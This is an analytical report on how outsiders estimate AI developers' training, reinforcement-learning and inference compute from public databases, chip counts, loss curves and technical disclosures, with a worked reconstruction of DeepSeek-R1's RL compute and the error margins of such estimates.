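# Estimating AI leads when reinforcement-learning and inference compute are not disclosed

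## What is being measured, and what outsiders can see

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the processing power that developers use to build and run models. More compute generally makes better models possible. Outsiders can also measure it more easily than ideas or talent, because chip makers report sales, data centers draw power and listed companies publish accounts. So analysts often start by comparing compute when they want to know how far one developer or country is ahead of another.

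Epoch AI, a research group, keeps the two most relevant public records. One is a database of more than 3,200 AI systems, which includes an estimate of the computation used to train each system when published details allow. The other is a count of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the count draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Neither record shows how a developer divides its chips between training the next model, running experiments and serving customers.

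### How developers train and run a model

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a short word or part of one) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Pretraining loss is the standard measure of how far off the predictions are on text the model has not seen.

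Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a math problem or writing a piece of code, and each attempt is called a rollout. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. This stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. RL is part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining.

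Inference is running a model to produce output. When a customer asks a question, the model generates its answer one token at a time, without changing its weights. Serving compute is the part of inference compute used for customers.

Generating a rollout is also inference. The chips do the same work when a model tries a practice problem as when it answers a paying user, but the developer then scores the rollout and trains on it. Developers therefore count rollouts as training, even though generating text may take most of the machine's time.

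In pretraining, a chip can process whole passages at once. In generation, it can produce each token only after the one before it, and memory speed tends to limit how fast it runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. The appendix to their analysis uses a still lower range of 1% to 10%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figures.

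### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Chip makers advertise a peak speed in FLOP per second, which depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers.

Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). For each kind of chip, they divide its peak 8-bit performance by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of one million Google TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, which equal 2.3 million H100e. The unit reflects only peak arithmetic, so it is a weaker guide to inference.

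Capacity is the number of chips a developer or country can use at a given date, usually measured in H100e. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by peak speed, time and utilization. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 30% of their 16-bit peak perform about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 10%, which is plausible for RL, they would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time and for the same rental bill.

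### Four quantities that share a name

People use "compute" for at least four different things:

- Chips owned: the hardware on a company's books or within a country's borders.
- Chips used: the hardware available to a developer, whoever owns it.
- Operations performed over a period, such as all the FLOP a developer's chips carried out in 2025.
- Operations that went into one released model, from pretraining through RL. This is the final training run.

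The compute an AI developer uses can differ greatly from what it or its parent company owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind gets only part of what Google owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced US developers together probably used less than half. Newly sold chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows half a quarter to two quarters for this. It counts chips as "used" if they are available for use, so some may be idle at any moment.

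Even the count of chips used depends partly on judgment. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch AI thinks that the choice of whether to credit those chips to the model's developer could move an estimate by 10% to 25%.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training accounted for roughly a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. R&D compute also covers experiments, synthetic data (training text written by models) and models that are never released. Final training's share of operations was probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a large planned run.

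These quantities can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Yet the company's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Someone who looked only at released models would have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

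### An accounting identity

Everything a developer's chips can do over a period has to go somewhere:

capacity × time × utilization = pretraining + reinforcement learning + experiments and synthetic data + serving + idle or other work

Both sides of the equation are in FLOP, with capacity converted from H100e at the H100's peak speed. Utilization is the average for chips that are working. Idle chips perform no operations, so the idle term counts the operations they would have performed at that average rate. Unreleased models are included under experiments, so the first three terms on the right add up to R&D compute.

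With one unknown term, the identity would give the answer by subtraction. In practice several terms are unknown at once:

| Term | Visibility | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Partly public | A few disclosures of power; estimates from power, spending and known data centers |
| Utilization | Hidden | Assumed ranges |
| Pretraining | Partly public | Estimates for individual released models |
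| Reinforcement learning | Mostly hidden | No regular record |
| Experiments and synthetic data | Mostly hidden | A remainder, where a company's R&D spending is known |
| Serving | Partly public | Reported spending and revenue |
| Idle or other work | Hidden | Nothing direct |

The entries marked "partly public" rest on little disclosed data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI is the only leading US lab to have disclosed its capacity over time. OpenAI's figures are for electrical power, at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For Anthropic's division of compute in 2025, Epoch AI relied on reporting by the news site The Information, which put training at $4.1 billion. A 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue implied another $2.7 billion for inference. Converting these dollar figures to FLOP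 requires a price per chip-hour and a utilization rate.

Uncertainty about utilization alone can outweigh the other terms. Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e. Running for a year at 10% of 8-bit peak, that fleet would perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, and at 20% it would perform twice that. The difference between those two guesses is nearly fifty times the 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP training run calculated above.

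### How disclosure shrank

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without stating its size, hardware or training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons.

Disclosure has since risen and then fallen. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when several companies revealed the FLOP and hardware behind their main models for the first time, and then dropped to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop reflects new indicators and newly added companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is a clearer example of reduced disclosure because it gave a training figure of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025. Training compute was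 among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The 2025 index has separate indicators for compute for the final run, compute including R&D, and how a company allocates compute internally. Together, these are close to what an outsider would need to fill in the identity.

For a while, an estimate of a released model's pretraining compute covered nearly all of its training compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling, in which OpenAI increased pretraining compute a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so an estimate that left out post-training was about 1% too low.

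Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much heavier RL effective, which produced reasoning models. Epoch AI cites one estimate that compute for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and an estimate based on pretraining alone would then miss half of the final run's compute. Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year, and actual growth surely differed between companies, but a trivial omission could become a large one within a single model generation. The compute used to serve models grew too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places heavier RL, more inference compute and the use of reasoning tokens, the working that a model writes out before it answers, within the same few months.

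Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic became somewhat more open by publishing data on their pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4 and remarked that labs rarely share such data. The OpenAI figures cover 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss on these models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

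Pretraining loss is useful evidence about pretraining progress, but it cannot replace the missing compute figures. Better data or algorithms can lower loss without any extra compute. Loss also does not depend on RL, as Kaplan points out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gain largely to RL.

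### Compute leads and capability leads

A compute lead can be measured as a ratio, the leader's compute divided by the follower's, or as the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. If the ratio is R and the follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the lead in years is ln R / ln g.

Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 are 1,743,000 H100e for OpenAI and 1,190,000 for Anthropic, a ratio of 1.46. Anthropic's estimated capacity had grown 5.7-fold in a year, from 209,000 H100e. At that pace, Anthropic would reach OpenAI's December 2025 capacity in about two and a half months. If it instead grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take five months. Anthropic would still be behind in both cases, because OpenAI would have kept adding chips.

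The ratio between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is only 1.10, and the 90% interval for DeepMind runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100e, so DeepMind was quite possibly ahead.

A capability lead is a gap in what models can do, as measured by tests. It can also be expressed as a time, by asking how long ago the leader's models scored what the follower's models score now. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on a cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its score matched what closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That figure does not directly measure how many chips Z.ai has or how long it would need to match a rival's fleet.

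The two kinds of lead often go together, but not always. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, despite its smaller final training run. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov holds pretraining loss constant and finds that the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models still rise about half as fast as the open-weight frontier does (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this carries over to closed models. If it does, much recent progress has come from outside pretraining, in the part of training that outsiders see least.

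A developer can also use its extra chips for purposes other than improving its models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference for roughly a billion users, so a rival with fewer chips and fewer customers could have had as much compute for research.

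## How public databases estimate a model's training compute

Most comparisons of training compute draw on Epoch AI's AI Models database, which now covers 3,731 models. When a developer publishes its own figure, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise, its staff estimate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and the training time. When they have too little information for either method, they can infer compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes all three estimation methods.

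### Counting operations

The count starts from the model's parameters, which are its adjustable weights. As a token passes through a language model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backward through the model to find how each weight should change, which costs about 4 FLOP more. That gives a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

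If the developer goes through the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

The rule uses active parameters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. In its technical report, DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would have made the estimate about 18 times as high.

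Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the data, because estimates from hardware usually need an assumption about utilization.

### Working from chips and time

The hardware method multiplies chips, time, peak speed and utilization, as in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilization. DeepSeek reports that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of work. Those hours could have supplied 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. The two methods agree if utilization was 33%. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30% to 50% utilization would have estimated 3.0 to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close enough for most purposes.

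Whether the hardware-based estimate agrees with the operation count depends on which peak speed the analyst uses. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, and training reached only 17% of that peak. An analyst who assumed the usual 30% to 50% utilization of the 8-bit peak would get an estimate two to three times the operation count.

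Meta's Llama 2-70B is another easy case. In its notes on the model, Epoch AI estimates training compute at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours, assuming 40% utilization, and at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from parameters and tokens.

Training compute is harder to estimate for closed models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed 6.1 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 corresponds to a utilization of 31% to 35%. That utilization is ordinary, so the main uncertainty is whether the leak is accurate.

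Even the basic inputs are often missing. Epoch AI's database lists the type of training hardware for 32% of its models and the training time for 15%. It lists utilization, in Epoch AI's preferred form, for just 63 models.

### What the error margins do to a ratio

Epoch AI gives each record one of three main confidence grades. With 90% probability, a "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The grade applies to whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, usually compute.

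A compute lead is a ratio of two such estimates, so it has a wider margin than either. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the margins combine like this:

| Grades of the two models | 90% margin on their ratio |
|---|---|
| Both Confident | Factor of 4.7 |
| Both Likely | Factor of 26 |
| One Confident, one Speculative | Factor of 37 |
| Both Speculative | Factor of about 130 |

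For example, Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 6 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, while V3's published details would make its estimate Confident. Taken literally, these grades mean that GPT-4 used between one-sixth and 230 times V3's compute, so they do not establish which model used more.

This probably overstates the doubt about GPT-4, since the leaked chip count and duration fit together well. Also, if an analyst assumes the same utilization for two similar models and is equally wrong about both, the errors cancel in the ratio. Still, a twofold or threefold lead between two closed models is well within the margin of error unless their developers have disclosed something.

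### Fine-tuning and post-training

Epoch AI's documentation is slightly inconsistent about what "training compute" includes. Its page on estimation puts fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) in a separate column, but its list of fields defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. Epoch AI has a separate fine-tuning figure for 260 models, or 7% of the database. The list has no field for reinforcement learning or for post-training as a whole.

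The database may be changing. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a third-party copy of it with about 21,000 entries, has fields for post-training compute and for the lower and upper bounds of the training-compute estimate. DataHub does not say how many entries have these fields filled in.

For several open models, the recorded figure seems to cover only pretraining. Alibaba says it pretrained Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, on about 36 trillion tokens. The counting rule gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's table of notable models. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which also matches the table. Both models also went through reinforcement learning, but the table's figures appear to include no compute for it.

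DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, is an exception. Epoch AI lists it at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.4 × 10^24 for V3, so it appears to have added about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the later training.

Estimates of RL compute also depend on the counting method. Epoch AI's instructions are to calculate training compute from chip-hours or from gradient updates, the steps in which training changes the weights. Generating rollouts doesn't change the weights, so a count of gradient updates would leave out the compute used for it, even where that was most of the total, while an estimate from chip-hours would include it.

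### Which models have no estimate

Epoch AI has training-compute estimates for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. Coverage is better for notable models: 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had an estimate, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI did not think the missing estimates mattered much for forecasting how many models would pass a given level of compute. They matter more for comparing developers, because they are not missing at random.

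Epoch AI's table of notable models with training-compute estimates runs to September 2025 and includes 22 models from that year. It includes four of the leading closed US models released between February and August 2025 (Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4) but omits four others (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5). It has no large Google language model from 2025. It does include DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, the best-known open Chinese models of the same period.

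Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, and many developers of such models also publish the number of training tokens. For a closed model, both numbers may be unavailable.

Even when a model's weights are open, outsiders cannot always check the result against hardware. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For more than 40% of the models, they found no indication of which chips the developer had used. DeepSeek trained V3 entirely on Nvidia hardware but reportedly used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips for its newer V4, so the calculation used for V3 would require more guesses for V4.

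Coverage of 2026 is less clear because Epoch AI's documentation gives no breakdown by year. At least one 2026 model has an estimate. Poleg's chart in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* includes only models in the database that have a compute figure, and its latest observation is from August 7, 2026.

Epoch AI's "frontier" label does not help to measure the gap. Its documentation defines a frontier model as one of the top 10 by training compute at release on one page, and as one of the top 5 on another. Under either definition, a model needs a compute estimate to qualify, so GPT-5 could be excluded even if it was the most capable model in the world when it was released.

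### Adding up the database by country

Poleg adds up the estimated compute of the notable models released each year and shows the shares of the United States, China and everyone else. When a model has developers in several countries, he divides its compute equally among those countries. He warns that the result describes Epoch AI's selection of models and is not a census of national AI investment.

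The 22 models from 2025 are a useful test. Their estimates add up to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, of which nine Chinese models account for 4%. But xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 make up 70% of the total by themselves. Small changes in what goes into the sum have large effects:

| Models included | Chinese share of 2025 total |
|---|---|
| All 22, as listed | 4.0% |
| Without Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 13.5% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 added at an assumed 10^26 FLOP each | 3.0% |
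| Without the 2024 pretraining behind DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | 3.5% |

Epoch AI evidently lacked the evidence to estimate GPT-5's training compute. If it had also lacked the evidence for xAI's two models, China's apparent share would have more than tripled with no change in China's actual compute. Including the missing closed US models would lower China's share.

The last row of the table corrects for double counting. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the entry for any model built on it. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in 2024, but most of that compute appears again under R1 in 2025. The same is true of Alibaba's QwQ-32B and its 2024 base model. The effect was much larger in 2022, when Google released PaLM and three models derived from it. Their four entries add up to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, although training them took less than 3 × 10^24.

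The totals support the claim that the largest known training runs of 2025 were American. They are poor evidence that the US had 24 times China's training compute, the ratio the list implies. They are even weaker evidence of either country's total compute, because final training runs are a small part of R&D compute and the totals exclude serving.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can still estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, with scores rising as compute increases. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. Using many benchmarks reduces the noise, and Epoch AI tests the curves on scores it left out of the fitting. It also considers what it knows about the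 developer's resources.

The method assumes that the new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. To account for this, Epoch AI compared the leading language models of 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The assumption does not hold for reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen by about 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

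A rough calculation shows how large the error can be. GPT-4 scored 126 on the index in March 2023, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025. At the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year, that gain would take almost five years. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year, so that much growth would imply over a thousand times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, running at 20% of its 8-bit peak, could not have performed that much computation in a year, so OpenAI did not use that much on one model. Most of the gain must have come from RL, better methods and more reasoning when answering.

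Ordinary pretraining improvements cause the same problem more gradually. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a curve based on 2019 methods would overestimate the compute of a 2025 model by a factor of 44. The largest runs in the study used 10^19 FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times less than DeepSeek-V3, so the factor of 44 may not hold for frontier models.

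A compute estimate based on benchmark scores can also be too low, as it probably would have been for Grok 4. That model has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's table, at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, but Transformer reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

A compute estimate inferred from benchmark scores cannot serve as independent evidence of why one developer scores higher than another. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such estimates from any study of how compute affects benchmark performance. Its database has a field showing how Epoch arrived at each figure, which is worth checking before comparing the compute behind two models.

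### Can pretraining loss reveal compute?

Pretraining loss looks like a better basis for the estimate because pretraining compute affects it more directly. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate OpenAI's measure, log-perplexity. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. Lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and 0.76 to about 47%.

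overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 8 times as much compute as GPT-3.5. If every 8-fold increase in compute lowered the loss by the same 0.08, reaching 0.76 would take about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

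That number depends heavily on its assumptions. Patel and Han's results imply that pretraining became about 1.9 times as efficient each year, and three and a half years of such progress would cut the estimate to around 1.2 × 10^26. But if GPT-4 took 16 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the 50-fold increase becomes 180-fold. The calculation also assumes a straight line, whereas loss normally falls more slowly as it approaches a floor, which would raise the estimate again. The resulting range is more than tenfold, which is not much better than a Speculative grade.

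The shape of OpenAI's curve is more informative than any single point. Cotra and Denain, working with a colleague at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the curve. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. This fits the evidence that OpenAI held back on pretraining compute for GPT-5.

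The change in 2026 is harder to explain. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and increased compute several times in quick succession. If so, the steep fall reflects both more compute and better methods, and the curve does not separate their effects. gw treats this as the default explanation until a better one appears, but does not claim to know that it is true.

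Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can change even if the model's grasp of the text does not. The break also doesn't appear in broader capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use multiple output tokens.

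These difficulties are worse when comparing developers, because different tokenizers, training data and test texts can all shift the loss. A lower loss at one company therefore does not show that it used more compute. Pachocki proposes loss as a common measure for the whole industry, and Kaplan has put Anthropic's curve next to OpenAI's, but a gap between two companies' losses would mean little unless they tested their models on the same text and corrected for their tokenizers.

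OpenAI plotted its losses against date. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would separate the effect of compute from that of better methods and give outsiders the compute figures they have been trying to estimate.

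## Reinforcement-learning compute: what it consists of and how it is inferred

Figures for a model's pretraining compute exclude reinforcement learning (RL). Outsiders can estimate RL compute the same way they estimate pretraining compute, by counting operations or by working from the number of chips and how long they ran. But developers seldom publish the inputs for RL, and the two methods can give very different impressions of how large a run was.

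### Counting the operations

In each round of RL, the model makes several attempts at every problem in a batch. Generating the attempts, scoring them and updating the weights have different costs:

- Generating: each new token passes through the model once, which costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter.
- Scoring: a program that compares an answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, needs almost no arithmetic from the AI chips. A scoring model as large as the one in training costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads.
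- Updating: each token costs about 6 FLOP per active parameter, as in pretraining.

That gives a formula for the whole run:

RL FLOP ≈ steps × problems per step × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt × active parameters × (8 + s)

A step is one update to the model's weights, and s is the compute used for scoring, which ranges from 0 to 2 or more. The product of the first four terms is the total number of tokens in the model's attempts.

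The figure of 8 depends on how the developer runs the training. Using every attempt for two updates instead of one adds another 6. An attempt that the developer discards before the update takes only 2, plus any compute for scoring. For instance, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) drops any problem on which all the attempts get the same score, because equal scores don't show which attempt was better. Long attempts also take more compute per token, since the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones.

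Developers of open models publish the number of active parameters, and training charts often show the number of training steps. Some technical reports also give the number of problems per step and attempts per problem. They rarely give the average attempt length as a number, so analysts read it off a chart.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a small example. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the run had 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem. Epoch AI estimated 10,000 tokens per attempt from the visual midpoint of a chart, for a total of about 460 million tokens. With 14 billion parameters, the formula gives 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI got 4 × 10^19 because it counted 6 FLOP per parameter and left out the compute used to generate the attempts.

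None of the leading US developers publishes enough to fill in the formula for its main models.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented large example. It also shows how far off a careful outside estimate can be.

DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to V3's pretrained base model. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper omitted the number of problems per step and the number of attempts per problem. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* therefore used the values from an earlier DeepSeek project and estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI warned that these two settings were the biggest source of uncertainty, and that the estimate could, for example, be twice the true figure.

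DeepSeek supplied the missing settings later that year. In September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published a revised account in the journal Nature. The updated version of DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains the details needed for the formula:

| R1-Zero's RL run | Epoch AI's early estimate | From DeepSeek's later figures |
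|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Problems per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Attempts per problem | 64 | 16 |
| Total attempts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Average tokens per attempt | 4,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 (assumed) |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | 21 to 43 billion |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10^23 | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^22 |

The main remaining unknown is the average length of an attempt, which DeepSeek shows only in a chart. Epoch AI read it as 4,000 tokens, but that covers only roughly the first 8,000 steps. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and attempts became much longer. The average for the whole run is therefore probably above 4,000 tokens, and 8,000 tokens is a guess at the upper end.

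The last column uses 10 FLOP per active parameter instead of 8 because a second copy of the model, which DeepSeek used to keep the training from drifting too far, also had to process every attempt.

The early estimate was 40 to 80 times too high, almost entirely because of the two borrowed settings. The estimate is also probably the source of the extra 6 × 10^23 FLOP in Epoch AI's database entry for R1.

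DeepSeek's figures for its RL data do not match. R1-Zero's training drew 32 problems in each of 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in total. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 problems, but its list of RL data has only about 80,000 reasoning problems. R1-Zero may have used a different set from the one listed. If it used the listed set and the number of passes is right, the true FLOP figure would be even lower.

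DeepSeek also disclosed the chip time. R1-Zero's RL took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Making data for fine-tuning took another 5,000 and training R1 itself took 41,000, for a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million, which was three or four times too high. Its estimate of the number of operations was too high by a much larger factor, but it had also assumed that chips would run about as efficiently in RL as in pretraining. They ran much less efficiently, so the two errors partly canceled.

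V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million chip-hours and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1-Zero's RL took 3.8% as many chip-hours, and Khatri and colleagues give almost the same figure. It took 0.2% to 0.5% as many FLOP. These percentages differ by a factor of 8 to 16, so a ratio of RL to pretraining is hard to interpret unless it specifies chip-hours or FLOP.

The ratio also depends on what counts as part of R1. DeepSeek made R1 by fine-tuning V3's base model on examples that R1-Zero had helped to produce, then applying RL again, rather than by training R1-Zero further. R1's own training used 1.5% as much chip time as pretraining, while the whole project used 5.5%. Neither figure includes the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

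Fine-tuning was a larger part of the project than Epoch AI expected. DeepSeek's main fine-tuning set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and training went through it two or three times, for a total of 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI called this stage negligible, which was reasonable compared with 6 × 10^23 FLOP of RL, but fine-tuning is between an eighth and a third of the revised figure.

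### How much arithmetic a chip-hour buys

At the H800's peak 16-bit speed, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours could have supplied 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The run used 2% to 4% of that. Counting attention, the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, might raise the figure to 5%. V3's pretraining reached 33% by the same measure.

This is partly because generation depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Chips probably also spent time waiting for long attempts to finish. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 attempts in each round and divided them among 16 updates, so the run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. DeepSeek served the finished R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an attempt that reached the 32,768-token limit would take about 11 minutes, and chips that had finished shorter attempts would have sat idle until it ended. DeepSeek used a method that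 drafts several tokens at once to shorten these delays. It also moved models out of the chips' memory between the phases of each round, which takes time but does no useful arithmetic.

Each chip averaged 60 to 120 tokens per second over the whole run, about the speed at which DeepSeek served one or two customer requests. If scoring and updating ran at 30% of peak, they took about a tenth of the time, and generating and waiting took the rest, although generating accounted for a fifth of the operations.

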